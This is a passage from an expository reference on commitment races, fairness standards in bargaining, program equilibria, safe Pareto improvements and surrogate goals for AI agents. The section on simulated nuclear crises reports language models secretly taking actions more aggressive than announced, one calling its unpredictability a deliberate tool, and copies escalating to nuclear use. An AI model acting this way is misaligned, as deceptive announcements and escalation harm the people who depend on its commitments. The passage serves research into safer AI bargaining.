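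A commenter thought that always making rainbows was correct, since every world matters under both hypotheses and rainbows are easier to make. Demski answered that this would be right if humans valued a half-and-half mixture, but they may have definite values that they don't yet know. He acknowledged that the method has trouble when two hypotheses have exactly opposite values. Any change that helps one hurts the other, so the bargaining can't produce even a change that would benefit all the remaining hypotheses.

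Demski thinks the same approach could handle uncertainty about which starting beliefs are correct. In Chicken, though, it seems to make an agent safe from disaster but easy to exploit. Suppose a driver sees her opponent dare. He may be committed to daring, or he may be daring only because he foresaw that she would swerve. If she updates on what she sees, she swerves and gets 1 under either hypothesis. A policy of daring would get her 4 if he adapts to her policy but −5 if he is committed. The bargain can't give her less under the "committed" hypothesis than the 1 she would get by updating, so she swerves, and an opponent who foresees this will dare.

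Work on these ideas is still early. The LessWrong entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, describes the aim as allowing some changes in an agent's probabilities without fully updating on evidence. Soto says the question of which changes to allow has no general answer.

### Updating on thought but not on observation

A commenter on Soto's essay suggested another approach, in which an agent updates on everything it computes but not on what it observes. It would pay Omega after a coin toss, but not if Omega had instead used a digit of pi that the agent could work out. Such an agent has no reason to cut its thinking short, because it always acts on its latest conclusions. The commenter accepted that the agent would do badly if Omega often used digits of pi, but expected this to be rare.

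Soto replied that bargaining often has the same structure as the case of pi. In Chicken, an agent that follows this rule swerves if it works out that the other agent will dare. An agent that ignores its own computations and always dares can therefore exploit an agent that follows the rule. Choosing whether to follow the rule is then another game of Chicken, like the earlier choice between waiting and committing early.

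Soto also doubted that there is a sharp line between computing something and observing it, and cited the philosopher W. V. Quine's attack on a similar distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact. The commenter didn't see the difficulty, since the agent's designers could specify which channel its observations come through. But a driver may watch the other driver or simulate him, and learn either way that he will dare. Under the proposed rule, she might dare if she had watched him but would swerve if she had simulated him, even though she knew the same thing about him.

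The commenter was willing to lose some value and thought that an agent could compensate in other ways, such as by building another agent that had bound itself in advance. Soto answered that the agent would have to decide this early, before it had thought much about anything. One clear advantage of the rule is that an agent following it won't knowingly enter a conflict with someone whose commitment it has worked out, so some exploitation may be worth accepting for people who mainly want to avoid catastrophic conflict.

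### Would capable agents become updateless?

Wei Dai wrote in 2023 that he was no longer sure whether updateless decision theory, his own proposal, was on the right track. It had looked like a clear advance because it seemed to handle Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and cooperation between twins. He now thinks it shows that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realised. One problem he listed is that agents can race to commit earlier in their reasoning, as well as earlier in time. Another is that nobody knows how to make an agent properly updateless about logic.

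Dai also gave an example in which CDT agents do better. Suppose that 90% of a population are updateless and 10% follow CDT, and that they meet in random pairs to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing each other's type. With the payoffs given earlier, the updateless agents do best as a group by cooperating, which earns them 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 each. The CDT agents defect and earn 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 each, so they have no reason to change their decision theory.

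One commenter thought this no more troubling than cheats doing well when others trust them. Another pointed out that updateless agents could also defect if they cared about outcompeting the others. Dai noted that a few updateless agents in a population of CDT agents would have no such advantage, because the CDT agents would defect against them. His example undermines the assumption that competition will make every capable agent updateless.

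Soto is unsure which kind of agent would last longer in a contest. An agent that always dares wins a lot where its starting beliefs are right but suffers badly where they are wrong. An agent that updates avoids those disasters, but others may exploit it until it has little left.

Another of Dai's commenters argued that no theory could do best against every opponent. In Chicken, any sane theory swerves against a mindless opponent that always dares. But two agents who follow the same ideal theory would treat each other alike, perhaps by tossing a coin to decide who swerves, so the mindless opponent does better against the theory than another follower of it would. The commenter was developing a method in which agents start with high demands and lower them until they agree. Even with this method, an agent gains by lowering its demands slowly against one that lowers them quickly, so the choice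 of pace becomes another game of Chicken.

Soto puts the probability below 50% that most superintelligences will converge on the same degree of updatelessness or easily coordinate without commitment races. He grants that they may discover, before committing to anything, that most kinds of thinking are safe. But he doesn't think intelligence alone makes this likely. As an AI becomes more capable, it gets better at beating humans at Go but not at beating a copy of itself, because the copy improves too. Similarly, more capable agents will find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to get a larger share from one another.

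## Would capable agents agree on what is fair?

Two agents who both want a fair deal can still fight if they measure fairness differently. Suppose Erin and Frank have 14 litres of water to share. Each values every litre equally, but Frank has only one can, which holds 10 litres. If they can't agree, they fight and spill it all. Frank's payoff is therefore at most 10, the two payoffs total at most 14, and the disagreement point is 0 for each.

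Frank proposes the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over the disagreement point. If Erin gets x litres and Frank gets the rest, the product is x(14 − x), which is highest when each gets 7 litres.

Erin proposes the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, published in 1975. It gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could gain from any agreement. Erin could gain at most 14 litres and Frank 10. If both get a fraction f, the water runs out when 14f + 10f = 14, so f is 7/12. Erin gets 8.17 litres and Frank 5.83.

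If each insists on the standard that favours them, they demand 8.17 + 7 = 15.17 litres between them. They fight over a difference of 1.17 litres, and both end up with nothing.

### Why both standards are reasonable

Bargaining theorists compare such standards by the principles they satisfy. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) lists the main ones. Nash's solution doesn't change when options that nobody would have chosen are removed, which supports Frank's claim to 7 litres. With a 14-litre can he would get 7 litres under either standard, and he would never put more than 7 in it. He sees no reason why a smaller can that still holds 7 should reduce his share by 1.17 litres.

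Erin can reply that Nash's solution sometimes leaves a player worse off when the options improve. Suppose two people can choose a deal worth 75 to each, one that gives 100 to either of them and 0 to the other, or any lottery over these. Nash's solution gives them 75 each. Then a new deal becomes available, worth 100 to one and 70 to the other. The product of the two payoffs is 7,000 instead of 5,625, so Nash's solution switches to the new deal, and one person loses 5 because the pair has more options. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would give both of them about 77, but it has a similar fault. If Frank got a bigger can, Erin's share under that solution would fall from 8.17 litres to 7.

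Other standards maximise the total gain or the smaller of the two gains, but unlike Nash's solution and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, they require some way to compare one person's gains with another's.

Stastny and colleagues call a clash of this kind normative disagreement. It doesn't arise in a symmetric game if the players can toss a shared coin, because every impartial standard then recommends the same thing. Many demands are also unreasonable by any impartial standard. If two players must choose between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), both outcomes are Pareto-optimal, but only someone who favours the second player would pick (1, 11). Impartiality doesn't settle the dispute over the water, though, because Erin and Frank are both being impartial.

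### Meeting in the middle

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky asks how players with different ideas of fairness should treat each other. He assumes that each player has some idea of a fair deal, but he grants that there is no canonical way to split utilities evenly and doesn't try to say which standard is right.

He proposes that each player start from the deal she thinks is fair and make a series of offers that get worse for both sides, but faster for herself. In his example, the offers are (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), with her own payoff first. The players settle where the two series meet.

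Erin's offers would start at 8.17 litres for her and 5.83 for Frank, and his would start at 7 each. If each gives up 2 litres for every litre the other loses, they meet at 5.83 for Erin and 4.67 for Frank. They waste 3.5 litres but avoid the fight. Exaggerating doesn't help either of them. If Erin opened by claiming 9.17 litres, she would end up with only 4.83.

Armstrong suggested a less wasteful version in the comments, in which a player who concedes doesn't reduce the other's payoff. Erin then gets the 7 litres that Frank considers her fair share, and Frank gets the 5.83 that Erin considers his. Both do better than under Yudkowsky's version. However, a player's claim now affects only the other player's payoff. A commenter objected that a "pirate", someone who likes to hurt others when he loses nothing by it, could claim all the water. The pirate would get as much as before and leave the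 other player with none.

The table shows what happens at different penalties. The last column is what Erin would lose by raising her opening claim by 1 litre.

| Other side's loss per litre conceded | Erin gets | Frank gets | Wasted | Cost of exaggerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Armstrong) | 7 | 5.83 | 1.17 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 6.87 | 5.70 | 1.43 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 6.61 | 5.44 | 1.94 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 (Yudkowsky's example) | 5.83 | 4.67 | 3.5 | 1 |

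Yudkowsky wanted a penalty because some agents may accept whatever the other side calls fair. Suppose a share e of the people Erin meets are pushovers of this kind. If she claims an extra litre, she gains 1 from each pushover and loses the amount in the last column with everyone else. For a penalty of r, that loss is r/(1 − r), so exaggerating is worthwhile when e is greater than r. A single pushover is enough if there is no penalty, but more than half of the people she meets would have to be pushovers if the penalty is 0.5. A higher penalty therefore protects better against exaggeration, but it also increases the loss when people honestly disagree about what is fair.

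The penalty also has to account for the other side's alternatives. In Yudkowsky's example, a buyer who is offered half as many paperclips at an unfairly low price loses nothing if she can get the same offer next door.

### An agent that gains by opting out

Both agents have to agree to the procedure, and *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* describes an agent that would refuse. Clippy, an AI that doesn't share human values, is in conflict with Friendly, an AI that does. Clippy would refuse because it is confident that Friendly will back down if the alternative is war, and because it doesn't mind war very much.

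Suppose Clippy and Friendly are dividing a pie worth 10. Clippy plans to demand 7, thinks there is a 90% chance that Friendly will settle for 3, and values a war at 2. Demanding 7 is then worth 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 2 = 6.5. If Clippy joins the procedure, Friendly will know that clashing demands lead only to a wasteful bargain instead of war, so it will have less reason to be timid. Clippy expects Friendly to insist on half in that case, so it opts out because joining would get it at most 5.

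DiGiovanni suspects that Clippy shouldn't be so confident, but says this would need a separate argument. Friendly could also promise to demand no more if Clippy joins than it would have demanded otherwise. If a clash under the procedure would give Clippy 4, joining is now worth 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 4 = 6.7, and Clippy should accept. But to trust the promise, Clippy has to know what Friendly would have done in a situation that never comes about, which is harder to check than an ordinary commitment. What Friendly would infer about Clippy from its decision to join or stay out also matters.

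### Who adapts to whom

Yudkowsky's responder in the Ultimatum Game turns down an unfair offer just often enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it. Soto pointed out that the proposer can use the same method on her. Suppose he thinks a split of 6 for himself and 4 for her is fair, and sees that she insists on 5. He can accept her terms slightly less than four times in five, so that insisting on 5 earns her slightly less than 4 on average. She would then do better to adopt his standard, but her policy gives him the same kind of reason to adopt hers, so each method works only if the other player adapts.

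As mentioned earlier, Yudkowsky replied that capable agents would make sure nobody could gain by outmanoeuvring them. He denied that they would play as if in a contest where each picks a number for its level of sophistication and the higher number wins $9. He said he would refuse every offer below $9 from anyone who did play that way.

Soto answered that the contest of numbers was only an illustration. He argued that Yudkowsky's rule is itself a standard of fairness, applied to methods of bargaining instead of to shares, and that other superintelligences may not accept it. Refusing also hurts the responder. If she turns down $1 to punish a stubborn proposer, she loses the dollar, and she may have missed larger gains from players who would have adapted to her.

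Soto seems right that a rule for settling disputes about fairness can't guarantee agreement, since agents can disagree about the rule as well. Yudkowsky's rule could still help if fewer agents dispute it than dispute how to split the money. Neither has shown how many would dispute the rule. Another participant in the discussion said he knew of groups of people, all trying hard to be rational, who ended up permanently punishing one another because their principles differed slightly.

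### Reasons to expect agreement

Agents who bargain with many others have a reason to use the standard of fairness that most others use, because under Yudkowsky's procedure a player with an unusual standard wastes more in every deal. A standard that stands out, because it is symmetric, for example, could therefore become what he calls a galactic Schelling point, a choice that everyone makes because they expect everyone else to make it. DiGiovanni accepts that evolution tends to produce creatures that value symmetric kinds of fairness for their own sake.

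Repeated dealings can have the same effect. In Yudkowsky's fiction, children play a version of the Ultimatum Game for sweets. When one rejects another's offer, both know that nobody was trying to cheat, and over many rounds they come to agree on what is fair. He adds that people wouldn't play this way with real aliens.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues in *acausal normalcy* that even civilisations that can never communicate could arrive at shared norms. He says each can write down an argument about the other instead of simulating it. This takes far less computing power and need not go on forever, unlike the simulations within simulations that people often imagine. One way to do this is with a short result in logic called Payor's lemma.

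Let x be the statement that all the agents uphold a certain norm. Let y be the statement "if x is provable, then x is true". Suppose that every agent's policy is to uphold the norm if y is provable. It follows that they all uphold it:

1. If x is true, then y is true, because a conditional with a true conclusion is true.
2. This is a matter of logic, so if x is provable, y is provable too.
3. If y is provable, every agent upholds the norm, so x is true. This is just their policy.
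4. From lines 2 and 3, if x is provable, then x is true. That is y.
5. Lines 1 to 4 are a proof of y, so y is provable.
6. By line 3, x is true.

No agent has to predict what the others will do before deciding. But the proof works equally well whether x concerns Nash's solution or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. It also assumes that all the agents are considering the same x, so they can't use it to choose which standard to consider.

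Critch suggests that norms about boundaries are the most likely to be shared. Skin, fences, firewalls and national borders all separate one party from another, and very different minds could notice this and think of a norm against crossing them without consent. He doesn't argue for this at length. If he is right, many civilisations may agree that invading one another is wrong, which would help settle what counts as a threat. It would help Erin and Frank less, because they could respect each other's property and still disagree about how to share water that belongs to neither of them.

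Wei Dai asked Critch why civilisations would develop norms at all, when they could combine their values into a single utility function and maximise that. Critch answered that they would first have to decide how to combine those values. In the water example, maximising a weighted sum gives Erin all 14 litres if her weight is slightly larger, but gives Frank 10 and Erin 4 if his is slightly larger. Maximising the product gives them 7 each. A civilisation could also exaggerate its preferences before the merger to get more from it. Choosing the method is therefore another bargaining problem.

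Dai also suspected that most of the parties might be AIs that other civilisations had built by accident, which would make their norms even harder to guess. One critic of Critch's essay thought that humans may be missing some very important fact about the wider universe. For example, most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals and have a norm against them. Critch strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover or obey such norms.

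### Reasons to doubt it

A policy of making fair demands and resisting unfair ones fully solves the problem only if nearly everyone follows it. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni says that to achieve this, agents who have to commit before they can communicate would need to share a whole decision procedure, not just a decision theory, and to know that their choices are correlated.

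Two agents may both accept LDT and still describe the same problem differently, notice different evidence about each other or use different shortcuts where exact calculation is impossible. One might see the problem as dividing 14 litres of water, and the other as filling two containers. The first description leads naturally to 7 litres each and the second to 8.17 and 5.83, and neither is a mistake in decision theory. If their reasoning differs like this, an agent that makes a modest demand has little reason to think that the other will do the same.

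We can reasonably expect capable agents to converge on the best method for many kinds of problem, but bargaining is harder because the best method depends on who else is bargaining. Suppose an AI can demand 5 or 6 out of 10, and everyone accepts a demand for 5. Demanding 6 is better if more than five in six of its counterparts would accept 4. An AI that has mostly dealt with cautious trading programs, nine in ten of which accept 4, learns to demand 6. An AI whose counterparts accept 4 only half the time learns to demand 5. Each has learned the right lesson from its own history, but two AIs that learned from cautious counterparts will both demand 6 and fight when they meet. Agents with different prior beliefs could end up in the same position without any history.

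DiGiovanni adds that agreement about fairness may not be enough. An agent can know which split is fair and still demand more because it expects the other side to give way. He is therefore less interested in finding a more attractive symmetric solution than in how to deal with agents that have an incentive to reject every symmetric solution.

### Would selection favour one decision theory?

Agents might also come to reason alike because those that reason badly lose their resources. Many defenders of LDT expect it to win such a competition. In one of Soares's examples, Alice and Bob know that a market will offer them one of two trades, with equal probability. Either Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, or the reverse, and they can't pay each other afterwards. If they accept whichever trade comes up, each gains $499,999.50 on average. LDT agents will accept the trade even after learning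 which of them will lose the dollar.

DiGiovanni answers that CDT agents who anticipate the situation can also commit to accepting. If they don't anticipate it, the loser has a reason to accept only if the other agent's willingness to accept depends logically on his own, and that dependence would need a separate argument.

A commenter replied that CDT agents who make such commitments in every case have effectively become LDT agents. DiGiovanni disagreed, arguing that selection favours behaviour that others observe and respond to, so a commitment made for this reason needn't extend to cases where nobody responds. For example, someone who faces a single counterfactual mugging and never had a chance to influence Omega's prediction just loses $100 by paying.

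Fair demands may earn an agent a good reputation over thousands of small deals, and selection could then favour agents that make them. But if two agents have to commit before either can see what the other has done, a fair demand can't improve the other's behaviour. Selection may therefore produce agents that are fair in public without determining how they would act in a single high-stakes encounter.

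### What simple learning systems do

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, gives some evidence about which decision theories training produces. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Bell and colleagues showed in 2021 that a common type of learner can settle only on ratifiable policies. A policy is ratifiable if an agent who expects to follow it sees no better act. In Newcomb's problem, the ratifiable policy is to take both boxes.

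A learner of this type estimates how much each act earns, usually takes the act with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another. Suppose it usually takes only the opaque box, so the predictor puts $1,000,000 in it. When the learner occasionally tries taking both boxes, it earns $1,001,000, so it switches to taking both. The predictor notices the new habit and leaves the opaque box empty. Taking both now earns $1,000 and taking one earns nothing, so the learner keeps taking both and never finds out that its switch cost it $999,000 a round.

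An earlier experiment seems to point the other way. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) tested basic learners on versions of Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and found that they learned the act with the highest expected utility. The difference may depend on whether the prediction matches each separate act or only the learner's general habit. In the first case, a learner that tries taking both boxes usually finds the opaque box empty, so its average payoffs favour taking one. In the second, they favour taking both. How an AI learns to treat such problems may depend on training details that its designers never thought of as decision theory.

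Stastny and colleagues tested whether learners that cooperate well in training would also cooperate with partners they had not trained with. One of their games is a variant of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different ones.

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Going to Bach gives the two players the highest total payoff, and going to Stravinsky gives them equal payoffs. Tossing a shared coin to choose the concert gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, which maximises the product of their payoffs. An agent trained to maximise the total will always choose Bach and an agent trained to avoid inequality will always choose Stravinsky, so both get nothing when they play each other.

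The researchers trained pairs of agents separately, on this game and three others, and then had agents from different pairs play each other. In games with a single cooperative outcome, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, these agents usually cooperated. In the bargaining games, they did somewhat worse than agents who had trained together, even when both followed the same standard of fairness, and much worse when their standards differed. One learning method had no explicit standard of fairness, and in the concert game its separate training runs settled on different concerts, so agents from different runs failed to coordinate. This is a small-scale case of DiGiovanni's worry, since these agents shared a learning method and differed only in their histories.

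In another game, some agents mistook a different standard of fairness for cheating and punished opponents who were trying to reach a fairer outcome. Kokotajlo describes a similar case, in which two AIs each take the other for a bully.

Stastny and colleagues then built agents that accept several standards. When such an agent notices that its opponent is following a different standard, it picks again at random from its list, and it punishes only real defection. If two agents in the concert game accept the same two standards, they should need two picks on average to match. Coordination failed only when the two lists had no standard in common.

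However, flexible agents are easier to exploit. An agent that accepts either concert always ends up at Stravinsky when it meets one that accepts only Stravinsky. If it prefers Bach, it gets 2 instead of 4. Stastny and colleagues conclude that agents face a trade-off between cooperating reliably and resisting exploitation, like the one Soto describes for updateless agents. Their agents knew each other's payoffs exactly, which real bargainers seldom do, so the experiments leave out one common cause of failure.

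### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

More recent experiments use language models, which are trained on human writing and can explain their choices. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

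Threats seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear moves, which ranged from alerts and warnings to strikes, and after 18% of the moves that involved using nuclear weapons. Eight of the options were concessions of various sizes, but no model ever chose one, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, in 6.9% of choices. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

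The three models treated commitments very differently:

- Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time when stakes were low. In the middle range of escalation, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time.
- Gemini matched its announcements only half the time overall. It sometimes went further than it had announced at every level of escalation, and it described its unpredictability as a deliberate tool.
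- GPT-5.2 was honest and restrained in games with no deadline, and it lost all of them against the other models. With a deadline, it escalated sharply and won 75%.

An earlier tournament by Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) found similar differences in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this lost them many points. So models from different companies haven't yet converged on one way of bargaining.

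Copies of the same model did not reliably keep the peace either. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on turn 4, and the game ended by turn 7. Two copies of Gemini reached it on turn 1. Two copies of GPT-5.2 reached it on turn 6 but played on until turn 40. This is weak evidence against the hope that similar agents will recognise that their choices are correlated, because each model played only one game against itself and the two sides were in different positions. One state had better technology, and the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader described as willing to take risks.

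The set-up may also have encouraged escalation. Payne gave the models characters to play, and their training data presumably includes a lot of writing about nuclear strategy. Every game ended with a winner, and scenarios often stressed what a leader would lose by backing down. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the scenario's story.

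Payne's models couldn't read each other's code, prove what they would do or bind themselves to a deal. More capable agents might be able to do these things, which could help them avoid many of these fights or let them commit to incompatible demands more firmly than these models could. A peaceful tournament would have been just as hard to interpret. Today's language models learn from much of the same human writing, and they could agree about fairness for that reason alone, so their agreement would be little evidence that AIs without such a shared background would agree.

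## Can conditional commitments and fallback agreements limit the damage?

An agent in a commitment race binds itself before it learns what the other agent has committed to. Two computer programs could avoid this problem if each read the other's code before acting. Game theorists study such cases as program games, in which each player submits a program that takes the other player's program as input and returns an action. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs in which no player could do better by changing only their own. Tennenholtz introduced the concept in 2004, according to *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026).

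### Programs that read each other

McAfee described a simple example in 1984. His program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it in the Prisoner's Dilemma, they get 2 each. If one player submits a different program, McAfee's program defects and that player gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though they play only once.

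McAfee's program is brittle because it compares text. Two programs that behave in exactly the same way would defect against each other if one of them contained an extra comment. There are two well-known ways around this:

- A proof-based program cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two such programs may seem to be stuck waiting for each other, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that both find the proof. The reasoning resembles the proof from Payor's lemma given earlier.
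- A simulation-based program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. The 5% chance applies at every level, so the simulations within simulations end after 20 levels on average. The last simulated program cooperates and all the others copy it, so two such programs always cooperate. A program that always defects gets only 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1 against one of them.

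DiGiovanni points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that CDT agents can use all these programs, because one program causally affects another by being read. Suppose a CDT agent thinks there is a 30% chance that the other player will submit McAfee's program, and that otherwise the other player will always defect. Submitting McAfee's program is worth 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3 to her, and always defecting is worth 1, so she submits McAfee's program. She would still defect if she could only cooperate or defect unconditionally.

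### Why the bargaining problem remains

Programs like these can support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. According to a general result called a folk theorem, any payoffs the players can reach together are possible in equilibrium, provided each player gets at least what she could guarantee on her own (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*).

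Some of these equilibria are unfair. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two programs could use a shared coin toss to choose between payoffs of (3, 0) and (2, 2) when they face each other, and defect against any other program. The row player gets 2.5 on average and the column player gets 1. The column player can't do better by changing his program, because the row player's program would then defect.

Others are wasteful. In Chicken, a driver can guarantee herself 1 by swerving. Suppose both drivers submit a program that dares against every program except a copy of itself. Against a copy, it follows a shared lottery in which both drivers dare and crash one time in five, and both swerve otherwise. Each gets 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 5 = 1.4 on average. A driver who submits a different program faces an opponent who dares, and so gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching alone, although both would be better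 off if they dropped the lottery and always swerved against each other.

The folk theorem also doesn't guarantee that the players will reach an equilibrium. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting. They meet only if the assistants choose the same one of three time slots, and otherwise each person gets 0. The first slot is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second person. The second slot reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each.

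One possible program demands its owner's favourite slot but accepts the other person's favourite if the other program always insists on it. If each person thinks the other will probably submit this flexible program, each does best to submit one that always insists on their own favourite. Both do so and the meeting never happens, even though each program could read the other.

### Safe Pareto improvements

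Since the players may never agree on a deal, some researchers look for ways to make disagreement less harmful. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country's parliament lets a commission it trusts choose the strategy. Each commission decides whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army.

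| | Both have armies | Neither has an army |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If only one country has an army, it gets 5 and the other gets −5. Raising an army is therefore better whatever the other country does, so both raise one. If both then demand the desert, they fight a war.

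The parliaments can improve on this without predicting what the commissions will demand. Each tells its commission not to raise an army, but to treat a clash of demands as if it were still worth −3. Each instruction applies only if the other parliament gives the same one. The commissions face the same choice as before, so they should demand the desert in the same cases. But if both demand it, each country gets 1 instead of −3.

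This is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off as they would have been under the original way of playing, however it would have turned out. Oesterheld and Conitzer rely on two assumptions about the commissions. First, the commissions never choose an act that is worse than some alternative whatever the other side does, and removing such acts from the game does not change how they play. Second, they play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the acts and the scale of the payoffs.

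The parliaments don't need to agree on who should get the desert, or even on how likely war is. If each commission demands it with probability 1/4, which is an equilibrium, war breaks out one time in 16, and the SPI raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If both commissions were certain to demand the desert, the SPI would raise each country's payoff from −3 to 1.

### When a softer crash causes more crashes

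The instruction to treat a clash as though it were still worth −3 is essential. Suppose both drivers in Chicken fit airbags, which raise the payoff from a crash from −5 to −1. If they drive as before, the airbags can only help. But daring is now worth the risk if the probability that the other driver swerves is above 2/3, rather than above 6/7. Suppose each driver puts that probability at 0.8.

| | Crash worth −5 | Crash worth −1 |
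|---|---|---|
| Expected value of swerving | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Expected value of daring | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| What both drivers do | Swerve | Dare |
| What each gets | 3 | −1 |

The airbags leave both drivers 4 worse off. To prevent this, each has to commit to driving as she would have without them. She could hire a driver and pay him as if a crash were still worth −5. If each hired driver believes the other will swerve with probability 0.8, both swerve and the owners get 3 each. At 0.9, both dare and crash, but the airbags mean that each owner loses only 1 instead of 5.

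Besides the airbags, the other side must be able to verify that the hired driver's pay determines how he drives, that his employer has no secret arrangement to reward him for daring, and that she didn't pick a bolder driver because she had airbags. Otherwise the other side has good reason to refuse, just as Clippy opts out in the earlier example because it expects Friendly to demand more.

Some commitments are easier to check because a player's actions would reveal a breach. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for SPIs that use only commitments of this kind, such as a promise to disarm by giving up certain actions.

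### Keeping the incentives the same

Another approach is to change all the payoffs together so that nobody has a reason to play differently. Sauerberg and Oesterheld use a harsher version of Chicken in which the second driver can also concede. Conceding gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would never concede on her own, since swerving is always better for her. But conceding produces a total payoff of 8, while swerving produces at most 6, and the drivers can use the difference.

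They commit to acts and payments that depend on what they write, and then each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper. For example, if the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays her 3, so they end up with 5 and 3. Other combinations of acts, payments and lotteries produce the rest of the table.

| | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
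|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. In both games, a driver should dare if the other driver's chance of daring is below 1/6, so she has no reason to become bolder. A crash is much less bad than before, but swerving has also become more attractive.

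This can't be done in the milder version of Chicken used throughout this reference, even if the drivers can pay each other. When both swerve, each gets 3, and their total of 6 is already the highest possible, so one driver can get more only if the other gets less. The rule that changes the payoffs must therefore leave 3 unchanged. But a "multiply and add" rule that leaves 3 unchanged and raises 1 must lower 4, so someone would be worse off.

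Sauerberg and Oesterheld get around this by bringing in an outsider who bets on the result. Suppose the payoffs in Chicken are sums of money. The drivers commit to actually swerving whatever they write on paper, so each gets 3. They then make payments that leave each of them with what they would have got if both had acted on what they wrote, and the outsider gets anything left over.

| What they write | What they keep | What the outsider gets |
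|---|---|---|
| Both "swerve" | 3, 3 | 0 |
| One "dare", one "swerve" | 4, 1 | 1 |
| Both "dare" | −5, −5 | 16 |

If the outsider expects each driver to write "dare" with probability 1/7, as in the equilibrium described at the start, her side of the bet is worth 16/49 + 12/49 = 4/7 on average. If she pays that much for it in advance, each driver is 2/7 better off whatever they write, so the threshold for daring stays the same. Nobody crashes, and the 16 that a crash would have destroyed goes to the outsider.

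The scheme fails if selling the bet changes how the drivers play. They must not try to raise the price by committing, before the sale, to writing "dare", and the outsider must have no way to influence them. They also mustn't learn the price before they choose, because they could infer something from it about how likely a crash is.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several of their methods, though not the outside bet, on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine acts per player. Letting players pay each other made SPIs substantially more common and more valuable than under earlier methods. But payments tended to make it harder to choose between SPIs, since payments can shift gains from one player to the other.

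### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a special case of an SPI that protects an agent from threats. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) imagine that Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has handed this decision to an AI agent and told it to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat is just as likely to work and costs her the same to carry out, but it does Bob no harm if she does.

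Suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $300, the advertisements would cost him $1,000, and his agent gives in to 70% of such threats. Without the surrogate goal, a threat costs him 0.7 × 300 + 0.3 × 1,000 = $510 on average. With it, the average falls to 0.7 × 300 = $210. Alice gets what she wants as often as before, so she has no reason to object. Bob also doesn't have to work out how likely she is to threaten him, which he would need to do if he offered to pay her to leave him alone.

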